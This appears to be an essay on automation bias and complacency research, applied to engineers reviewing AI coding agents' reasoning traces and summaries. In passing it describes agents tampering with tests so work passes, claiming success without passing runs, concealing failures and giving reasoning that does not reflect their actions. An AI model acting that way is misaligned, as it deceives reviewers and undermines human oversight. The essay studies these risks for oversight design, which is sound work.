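# Automation bias and the human review of AI reasoning

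## Supervisory control and the new task of reading AI reasoning

Automation bias occurs when people use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits and have since studied it in medicine, process control and other work in which people supervise machines. AI agents have now brought it into software engineering. These programs, built on large language models, plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The models write text as they work, and the people who approve the results can read that text or a shortened version of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias.

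### From underwater arms to coding agents

Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a machine does the work and a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Much of the early thinking about it concerned underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the sensors and mechanical arms of undersea vehicles, and how the operator's job changes with the degree of automation. Murky water and delayed signals made direct remote control clumsy, so engineers gave the vehicle a computer that could run by itself for short periods under restricted conditions.

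An operator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could have an experimental arm take a nut off a bolt by recording a routine in which the arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the thread and the routine started again. After recording the routine, the operator pressed one button and watched. The operator's work had changed from turning the nut to planning the routine, instructing the arm, monitoring the run and taking over if something went wrong.

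A pilot does the same kind of work when entering a heading, an altitude and a rate of descent into an autopilot and then watching the instruments. So does the operator of a chemical plant in which a computer keeps temperature and pressure on a set course through a batch. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that the plant operator can miss a developing fault, because the automatic controller compensates for it and the readings can stay normal until the fault has grown beyond control. If a cooling line slowly clogs, for instance, the controller keeps opening the valve a little further, and the temperature on the display hardly moves.

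Bainbridge argued more broadly that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves the person with the rare, abnormal cases. Those cases demand more skill than routine operation, but the person gets less and less practice because the machine does the routine work.

What the machine delivers determines how much the person still has to work out. A radar display shows a pilot a storm, and the pilot decides what to do about it. If a planning aid recommends a detour, the pilot has to judge whether it is a good one. When the automation turns the aircraft by itself, the pilot has to notice the turn and reverse it if it is wrong. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without regard to the person. At intermediate levels, the computer may carry out its proposal if the person approves, or act first and inform the person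 afterwards. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four stages at which a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

A coding agent does most of the work at all four stages. It reads the files, works out a fix, edits the code and runs the tests, and the person then approves or rejects the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about working with agents in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before an agent started, drew up plans with it, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed what it had produced. Sheridan's underwater operator had similar tasks, but the balance was different. The developers rarely watched the agent at work, and they talked most about reviewing its work afterwards.

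### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Research on poor monitoring is older than the computerised cockpit. Bainbridge cites work from 1950 on how soon people stop watching a quiet display effectively. The standard definition of complacency comes from a report on aviation incidents, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976), which described it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who asked in 1981 whether the term was useful to air safety, described complacency as a state of low suspicion. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) still used the 1976 definition, and by then complacency was commonly listed as a contributing cause of accidents.

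One such case appears in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of complacency research from the American research organisation MITRE. The review relays an analyst's view that pilots grow complacent when they rely too much on automation, with the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992 as the example. Such judgements are made in hindsight, when any check the crew skipped looks unjustified and it is easy to blame them for being complacent, even though nobody measured their state of mind.

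Defining automation complacency by conduct avoids some of this. It means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, and missing faults as a result. By this standard, someone who seldom checks a device that almost never fails, and does little harm when it does, is not complacent. The operator is also not always to blame. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance by operators, and "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance. In cases of abuse, the operator's job is whatever the machine leaves undone.

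Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996. It refers to using a machine's output in place of one's own checking, whereas complacency refers to how little a person checks. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong machine advice despite available contrary evidence, as when a pilot shuts down an engine that a warning system has identified even though the gauges show it running normally. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a pilot does not respond to falling oil pressure on the gauge because the warning light is off.

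Both terms describe people. A text that leaves out something important has a gap, but only a reader can make an omission error, by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. Complacency and bias are harder to separate. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats them as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part, and reports that both occur in experts as well as novices.

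### Reasoning as an instrument

Bainbridge thought that a machine that makes decisions is especially hard to supervise. A computer can weigh more variables than a person, and faster, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has poor grounds for overruling it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If people had to monitor the details, she argued, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace that they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. An operator who disagreed with a decision could then trace it step by step.

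Current language models appear to offer something like this. A model's chain of thought is the full text it writes while working towards an answer or action. Most users see only a reasoning summary, a shortened version that a second model usually writes. A "reasoning trace" is any reasoning text that a reader gets, whether the full chain of thought or a summary.

A reasoning trace comes from the system under supervision, or from a second model that has condensed that system's text, whereas an altimeter measures height independently of the autopilot. Nothing guarantees that the trace matches what happened. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and on agents whose reports concealed failures. Even an accurate trace may omit a consideration or action that affected the result. The engineer has independent evidence in the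 changed code and in tests that someone else wrote, but checking it takes the time that the summary was supposed to save.

The reader's role also matters. An engineer who approves an agent's work usually has a summary, the changed code and the test results. The engineer is also the agent's user and wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues emphasize this double role and the "approval fatigue" that sets in when an agent keeps asking for permission.

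A reviewer at the company that developed the model works under different conditions. An AI monitor, a model or classifier that checks another model's reasoning or actions, can block an action or alert a person. The reviewer who opens the alert already has a reason to be suspicious and can often read the full chain of thought. The danger is that the monitor will miss a fault, because then no one is alerted to review it.

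Outside evaluators, at a government institute or an independent testing organisation, deliberately look for faults and may spend days or weeks on one model. Lack of access threatens their work more than boredom does, because the developer largely controls which texts they get. Evidence that busy engineers skim summaries therefore reveals little about how well evaluators read, and an evaluator's success with a full chain of thought is no reason to assume that engineers read well.

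### One altered test among sixty changes

Suppose an engineer has to approve 60 agent changes in an eight-hour day. That allows eight minutes for each, with no breaks or other work. One change is to an invoicing program, where an existing test checks that an order totals 19.99. The agent's new code produces 20.00, and the agent edits the test to expect 20.00. The only statement about testing in the summary is that all tests pass.

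The statement is true, and the engineer can find the edited line by opening the list of changed lines. But the summary leaves out the edit, and an engineer who does not know about it cannot tell that the passing result is worthless as evidence.

Agents do take this shortcut. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists it as "test-oracle tampering", which covers changes to the tests, expected outputs or other files that decide whether code counts as correct. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking (getting the score without doing the task), includes editing the testing files among the ways an agent can cheat. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a related but cruder failure, the "unverified success claim", in which the agent states in its final message that the tests pass although the visible record contains no passing run. A reader could expose that claim by asking for the run, but this check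 would not help in the invoicing case, where the run exists.

The figure of sixty is invented, but reviewers do face this kind of pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The paper quotes a prediction by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it. In the project described in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), reading all the source code was already unrealistic. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Twelve of the 17 worked for one company,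 and they mostly delegated small tasks, so their habits may not be typical. An engineer with those habits would approve the invoicing change.

There are three ways this could happen, and the research on automation gives some reason to expect each of them.

The engineer may not open the list of changed lines because the summary seems fine and the previous 40 changes were fine. A smaller review queue or a required check might help in this case.

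The engineer may also open the list, see that 19.99 has become 20.00, and take the edit for routine tidying without registering what it means. Bainbridge described a similar problem in process plants, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring the engineer to open the file would not guarantee attention either.

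The remaining possibility is that the engineer cannot see the fault because the text leaves it out. If the engineer has only the summary, reading it more carefully will not reveal the fault. The engineer needs a different text or evidence from outside it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows why these distinctions matter. In its experiment, 36 programmers built short Python functions with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that contained one. They relied on the supplied checks alone in only six of the 43 failures. In another 28, they checked further but in ways that did not expose the defect: they reran the supplied example, asked the agent to review its own work, or tested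 for an unrelated problem. In five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, and in the last four they recognised it but did not manage to fix it.

Simple neglect was therefore a small part of the problem, although it was probably less common in the laboratory than it would be at work. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and had six tasks rather than a queue of 60. Even in these conditions, tasks in which they caught the defect took much longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it. These times include getting the code written, so they are only a rough guide to how long reviewing takes, but at 10.8 minutes each, 60 changes would take nearly eleven hours.

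The experiment did not test what happens when a summary omits a step, because the programmers had all of the code in front of them. But their most common failure was similar, in that they looked for reassurance in places where the defect would not show. An engineer who responds to the invoicing summary by rerunning the tests would be doing the same, since the tests will all pass.

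## Why people stop watching a reliable system

An engineer who has approved 40 good code changes in a row may not look at the changed lines in the next one. Since the 1980s, researchers have used flight and air traffic simulators to study when people skip such checks. People do so partly because the machine has performed reliably and partly because they have other work to do at the same time. The effect has been hard to find when people have no competing work.

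### An engine monitor that sometimes missed faults

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first, participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and monitored engine gauges. An automated routine detected and corrected most engine faults, and participants only had to catch the ones it missed.

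*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described an early version with 24 people in more detail. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults, and each fault moved the pointer on one of four gauges away from its normal position. For some participants the routine caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for some it caught 9 in every block. For the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. When the routine caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the pointer was the only sign of trouble. If the participant missed the fault too, the computer reset the gauge after ten seconds.

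The green light worked much like the line in the invoicing summary that all tests pass. The light was on because the routine had found nothing wrong, and a participant who relied on it had no reason to look at the gauges.

In the 1993 study, participants whose automation performed at a constant rate noticed 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose automation varied noticed 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every fault, whether the automation was constant or variable. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, but people who also had to operate a joystick and fuel pumps had too little attention to spare for them.

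Among participants with constant automation in the 1992 version, those whose routine missed seven of the 16 faults in each block did measurably no better or worse than those whose routine missed two. Both routines were poor by airline standards, since even the better one missed one fault in eight. With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference, but the result suggests that people can stop watching a rather poor system as long as it behaves consistently.

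The researchers had predicted that consistency would matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a view of a device that a person forms at the first encounter and that each similar encounter reinforces. If this is right, an agent whose failures come in clusters may keep its user more alert than one whose failures are spread evenly. The user would have to notice the clusters, though, and an agent's failures are often harder to see than a pointer off its mark.

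Some of the neglect may have come from following the instruction to focus on other tasks. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated. But they also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Both groups heard the same instructions, so this cannot explain the gap between them, but it does make the low figure of 33% harder to blame on the participants. Engineers often get similarly mixed instructions when an employer wants more changes approved and each one reviewed carefully.

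Faults were also far more common in these experiments than in most real systems. Even the better routine failed about twice every ten minutes. In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once, and about half of the participants who were busy with several tasks noticed. This is closer to supervising a good agent, which may make only one serious error in a long run of sound work. But the participants had used the automation only for a short laboratory session, whereas an engineer may have used the same agent for months.

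### When watching is the main job

An earlier experiment at the US Federal Aviation Administration had found almost no effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. The difficult part was spotting two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of the students had a computer aid that flagged such pairs. It caught 22 of the 24, missing one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

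The students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 pairs that it failed to flag, and the students without it detected 36. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to search less and so to miss more of these pairs. The aid clearly affected only speed, and only at the first failure, which the aided students took 28.2 seconds to detect on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for the others. By the last failure, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students had slowed down after two hours of searching.

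The researchers had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and they suggested that this instruction kept the students alert. In the researchers' experience, students took such simulations seriously. The radar students also had nothing to do away from the screen. Their result fits the later study, in which detection was near-perfect when people had only the gauges to watch.

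Thackray and Touchstone were cautious about their finding. They thought complacency might not be a significant problem over relatively short periods of monitoring, and they called for long field studies with rare, deliberately introduced failures to test for it in real controllers.

The two sets of experiments correspond roughly to two kinds of people who review AI reasoning. An outside evaluator whose job is to find faults in a model resembles the students at the radar screen. An engineer who reviews an agent's changes between meetings, messages and other coding is more like the people handling the joystick and the fuel pumps, and the research gives much more reason to worry about the engineer than the evaluator.

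### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of these participants were not professionals, but Galster and Parasuraman found a similar effect in trained general-aviation pilots in 2001. They tested the pilots with a real type of cockpit alerting system, which monitors the engines and displays a message when something is wrong. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system than when they monitored the engines themselves.

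Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers used it in a simulation of "Free Flight", a plan under which pilots would share decisions with controllers. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

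Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers looked, and those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often. This is better evidence than a missed fault alone because it measures checking directly. It doesn't prove that fewer looks caused the misses, since a controller struggling with other tasks might both look less often and take in less from each look.

Automation does not always make people slower to notice a problem. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot faced two gradually developing problems, both once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. In the first, one engine slowly lost power, and the pilots noticed after about 20 seconds in either mode. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 noticed because a pressure reading dropped, which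 the researchers took as a sign that the autopilot had freed the pilots' attention for the instruments.

The second problem was ice, which did not show on any instrument. It made the nose of the aircraft rise, and the autopilot compensated by moving the control column forward. On average the pilots noticed after 78 seconds on autopilot and 70 seconds when flying by hand, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. More worryingly, eight pilots on autopilot noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Pilots who kept their hands on the column during automated flight noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier than those who did not.

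These pilots had little opportunity to grow complacent, because six of their eight flights contained a problem and the researchers had asked them to call out anything unusual. The study does show that the benefit of freed attention depends on whether the fault appears where the person is likely to look. A coding agent can compensate for a problem much as the autopilot did. If it keeps hitting an error and eventually works around it, the finished program may run smoothly, and the repeated errors will appear only in the record of what the agent did.

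### How neglect builds up

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* combined the research up to 2010 into a single model. The model starts with the conditions that make a person more or less prone to reduce their checking. These include the system's reliability and consistency, the person's attitudes to technology and current state of mind, and the demands of the task, especially how much other work there is. An engineer who has 60 changes to approve and thinks well of an agent that is usually correct would be highly prone to check less.

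Asking people how much they trust the machine is not a reliable way to measure this tendency, because researchers who measured both stated trust and monitoring found only a weak link between them. People's reports of their own attention may also reveal little. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, students with the aid rated their attentiveness and effort about the same as those without it, although they had taken twice as long to detect the first unflagged conflict. Engineers who say in a survey that they do not trust their coding agent may therefore still not check its work.

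In the model's next step, the person pays less attention to the information behind the automation and more to other things, sometimes without deciding to. This has benefits. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time and found that people generally did better at the tasks they still performed by hand. An engineer who skips the list of changed lines likewise gains time for other work, which may be worth doing. But the people in the experiment later reported only 50% of the small irregularities that the experimenters had planted in the joystick task when it was automated, 40% for the gauges and 25% for the fuel.

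The comparison with gauges is weakest here. A person can see at a glance when a pointer has left its normal position, but a reasoning trace has no normal position to check against. The reader has to follow several sentences, compare them with what the agent was supposed to do, and perhaps open a file to see whether they are true. A person can check a gauge every few seconds while doing something else but can't read a page of reasoning that way, so other work may interfere with reading even more than it does with scanning gauges.

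Some differences favour the engineer reading a trace. A fault in the simulator lasted ten seconds, whereas a trace and a list of changed lines remain available until the engineer approves the change, and usually afterwards. The engineer can also put other work aside for ten minutes, which a person steering with a joystick cannot do. Reading is also more active than watching a row of motionless pointers, so it may hold attention better. None of the simulator experiments can show how these differences balance out. They support the general claim that busy people check steady machines less, but the figures of 33% and 82% don't measure how many faults an engineer would find in a trace.

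In the third step, the person's knowledge of what the system is doing becomes less accurate, but this has no visible effect. As long as the automation works, someone who has stopped checking it performs as well as someone who still checks, and probably gets more done. Engineers whose agents produce sound code see no effect either, and they may not see one even when the code is faulty. In the invoicing example, a customer might complain about a wrong total weeks later, and someone else might fix it without tracing it to the approval.

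Parasuraman and Manzey describe a process of learned carelessness, in which each skipped check that does no apparent harm makes the next one easier to skip. The effect can build up over a long period without failures. An engineer may treat 40 approvals that went well as a reason to approve the forty-first change without opening it. That reason is weaker than it seems if the engineer did not check those 40 changes, because the engineer then knows only that no problem has come to light so far. Skipping some checks can still be a sensible use of time.

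A second loop works in the opposite direction. When the person notices that the automation has failed, trust falls and checking increases. The 1992 experiment suggests that this correction can be incomplete. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters shut off the automated routine, so participants had to find every fault themselves. Those who had worked with constant automation improved, but still did worse than those whose automation had varied. They had the skill to do better, since both groups had done equally well when they practised by hand.

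The second loop is likely to be weaker still for people who read reasoning traces, because it depends on finding out about failures. If the summary omits a step and the resulting fault surfaces much later or never, the engineer doesn't learn from the failure, but still sees successes all day. For the second loop to work, a workplace would have to tell reviewers which of their approvals had turned out badly.

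Parasuraman and Manzey offered the model as a framework for further research, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Experiments provide good evidence for the effect of competing tasks, and the controllers' eye movements support the shift of attention. The evidence that carelessness grows over months of trouble-free use is weaker, because the simulator sessions described here lasted hours at most. This part of the model matters most for engineers who use the same agent every day.

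### Whether complacency explains anything

Some researchers object to the concept of complacency itself. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, a familiar notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They extended a criticism that Dekker and David Woods began in 2002.

Dekker and Hollnagel first objected that the term "complacency" replaces one label with another. If it means self-satisfaction or low suspicion, an investigator who uses it to explain an accident has still not identified anything measurable. They also argued that such an explanation cannot be disproved. If an investigator concludes that a crew missed a falling gauge because they were complacent, and the only sign of complacency is that they missed the gauge, no evidence can count against the conclusion. Because the term is so loose, people also apply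 it to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers pay less attention to presumed states of mind and more to what people do.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), three related concepts that had drawn the same criticism. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts and use them to predict performance, citing a large body of experiments. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether a concept such as workload is falsifiable, because a concept is not a statement of fact.

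*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (De Winter, 2014) proposed a compromise that places human factors concepts such as workload towards the "operational" end of a scale. A concept at that end gets its meaning mainly from how researchers measure it and need not correspond to a distinct thing in the mind. On this reading, researchers can keep using a measure of workload if it predicts errors, without settling what workload is.

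*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000) noted that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs but had little psychological theory to explain it. It proposed a mechanism in the form of a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduced the main experimental results, including the effects of varying the automation and of making the task more complex. The model may still have the wrong mechanism even though it matches known results, but it makes definite predictions that an experiment could contradict, which answers part of Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint.

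The critics are right about accident reports, but their objection is much weaker against the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues varied the consistency of the automation and the number of tasks, and counted the faults that people caught. Those results don't depend on the word "complacency." Defining complacency by how much a person checks also follows the critics' advice to study performance, although someone still has to decide how much checking the situation warranted.

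Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argued in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that their field has treated people as unreliable components whose variability designers should remove, when systems often work only because people adapt to conditions that the designers did not foresee. One of their examples is a study of anaesthetists who monitored patients during heart surgery with a new computer system. Before each operation, the teams used an elaborate procedure to rearrange the display so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they called the result the "normal" screen.

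The anaesthetists made some effort to keep watching. An engineer who sets up the review page to show edited tests first is making a similar effort, but an experiment that counts only missed faults would not record it.

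## Why people accept wrong advice even after checking

People who keep monitoring a machine can still act on its wrong advice, which is called a commission error. In several experiments, people made commission errors while the contrary evidence was on their screens, and some had opened that evidence moments earlier.

### Pilots and the wrong engine

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied pilots in a flight simulator who had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. The electronic checklist named one engine, while the ordinary instruments pointed to the other. Of the pilots with the electronic checklist, 75% followed it and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. The situation was confusing enough to mislead some pilots without the computer's advice, but that advice tripled the share who got it wrong.

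In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. A warning system falsely indicated an engine fire, while the other engine instruments showed no sign of one. Every pilot shut the engine down, and 67% of them later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

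Shutting down an engine after a fire warning is understandable, since a real fire may leave little time for reflection. The pilots' false memories are harder to explain. They had apparently come to believe that the evidence agreed with the warning, and if a colleague had asked whether they had confirmed the fire, many would have sincerely but wrongly said yes. An engineer who has approved a faulty change may have a similar false memory of checking the tests and finding no problems.

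*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with students that also appeared in a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported their position as they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges went into a red zone. An automated aid gave instructions on when to respond and what to do. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Six times in a little over an hour, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map.

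On average, the students followed the aid on 3.92 of those six occasions, or about 65% of the time. Of the 39 students whose results Skitka analysed, nine followed it every time and only one never did. The students knew the aid made mistakes. On average, they estimated that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Students who made more of these errors tended to agree, in a questionnaire, that the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. But they answered it after the trials, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that caused it.

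None of these experiments shows what the people who erred had looked at. The gauges were on the screen the whole time, and a student who followed the aid might have ignored them, glanced at them, or read them correctly and trusted the aid anyway.

### A log of every reading

Researchers in Berlin used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, to narrow down the reasons. The system, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Occasionally a fault occurs, such as a valve sticking open or a sensor giving false values, and an alarm comes on. An automated aid offers a diagnosis, but the operator has to identify the fault and order the right repair. Meanwhile, the operator also has to write down the carbon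 dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, about twice a minute.

The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis are hidden until the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph. Each then stays visible for ten seconds, and the computer logs each click. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults needed two readings, others needed three or four, and the most complex needed two readings and two interventions in the system to see how it responded. By comparing the log with this list, the researchers could tell whether a person had opened enough evidence to catch a wrong diagnosis.

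In two earlier experiments with this set-up, both published in 2008 by Bahner, Manzey and others, 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. In both, the people who made this error had generally not opened the readings they needed, and few people who opened all of those readings made it. At the time, getting people to open the readings seemed to be a simple remedy.

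The first of the 2012 experiments complicated this. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students for four and a half hours and tested their knowledge of the faults. On another day, 42 of them each worked with one of three versions of the aid. One gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated version carried them out once the student confirmed. The experimenters told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and explicitly warned them to check it. The aid then made 18 correct diagnoses over two hours, followed by a wrong one.

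Eighteen of the 42 students, about 43%, ordered the repair that the aid had wrongly suggested. The fault was not especially difficult to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed it correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, while the other seven had missed some of the necessary evidence.

Manzey and colleagues measured how long the students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, students who later caught its error worked at about the same pace as those who missed it. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while the others kept their usual pace. The researchers suspected that the students who missed the error had looked at the readings without taking them in, as people sometimes fail to notice an object directly in front of them. But those students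 might instead have understood the readings and quickly decided to trust the aid.

To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The student then had to report the aid's diagnosis, the readings they had opened and the critical relations between those readings.

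This time 11 students followed the aid. Six had checked only part of the evidence. The other five had checked all of it, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's wrong diagnosis, but the flow was much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, despite having opened both, according to the log. The fifth had understood all the contrary evidence but followed the aid anyway and could give no clear reason.

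Ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall the readings they had checked. Still, the finding is based on four people. The students also answered the questions after making their decision, so a student might have read the low flow correctly and then remembered it as normal because the diagnosis implied a normal flow, much as the pilots remembered signs of a fire. The unchanged pace in the first experiment favours the explanation that the students never registered the reading.

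The error rate was lower than before partly because half of the students had already seen the aid fail once. Of the 44 who had not, nine erred. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand, either five or 20, made no significant difference. This does not support the idea that carelessness grows with each success, although 20 diagnoses in two hours is very little experience compared with months of using a coding agent.

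The version of the aid made no significant difference in the first experiment either, but with 14 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed one. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which it did matter. Pilots used one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended what to do than when it only identified where the ice was. Pilots often followed the wrong advice even though they could feel that the aircraft's behavior contradicted it.

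### Three routes to the same error

The AutoCAMS experiments show three ways people can end up following wrong advice. They may not open the contrary evidence, may open it without processing it, or may understand it but discount it in favour of the machine.

Discounting was the rarest of the three in the second AutoCAMS experiment, with one case in 11, although it is what many people picture when they hear of someone trusting a computer too much. Skitka had already found some evidence against it in a pen-and-paper study. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft in which the computer indicated that the first engine was on fire and the gauges indicated that the second was failing. They chose which engine to turn off 18 times, given varying figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly went with the more reliable source and, on average, showed no preference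 for the computer, though some individuals leaned towards it and others towards the gauges.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, not because they give too little weight to the sources they check. The study provides better evidence that people don't underweight the sources they check than that they fail to check them. It made sure that the students knew what both sources indicated, so it could not show how often people open a source and fail to take it in. The students were also told in writing how reliable each source was. An engineer seldom knows how often an agent is right about a particular kind of change, and someone who has to guess can more easily favour the agent.

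An employer who requires people to open the evidence addresses the first route but may do nothing about the second. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, students with an aid opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly, and the rate did not decline over the two hours. A supervisor who saw only the log would have had little reason to worry about them.

### Doctors and wrong advice from language models

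In medicine, the person checking the advice often already has the contrary evidence in view. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them had the image in front of them, although they may have searched it less thoroughly after reading the suggestion.

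Some of this also happens with advice from people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried.

A language model usually gives reasons as well as a rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when a model's advice is wrong. The 44 physicians, who took part between June and August 2025, had all completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in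 which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

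These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Half of the second group's cases contained no inserted error, and only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. However, the trial had no group that worked without the model, so the results do not separate the effect of receiving bad advice from the effect of losing good advice. They also do not show how the physicians arrived at their errors.

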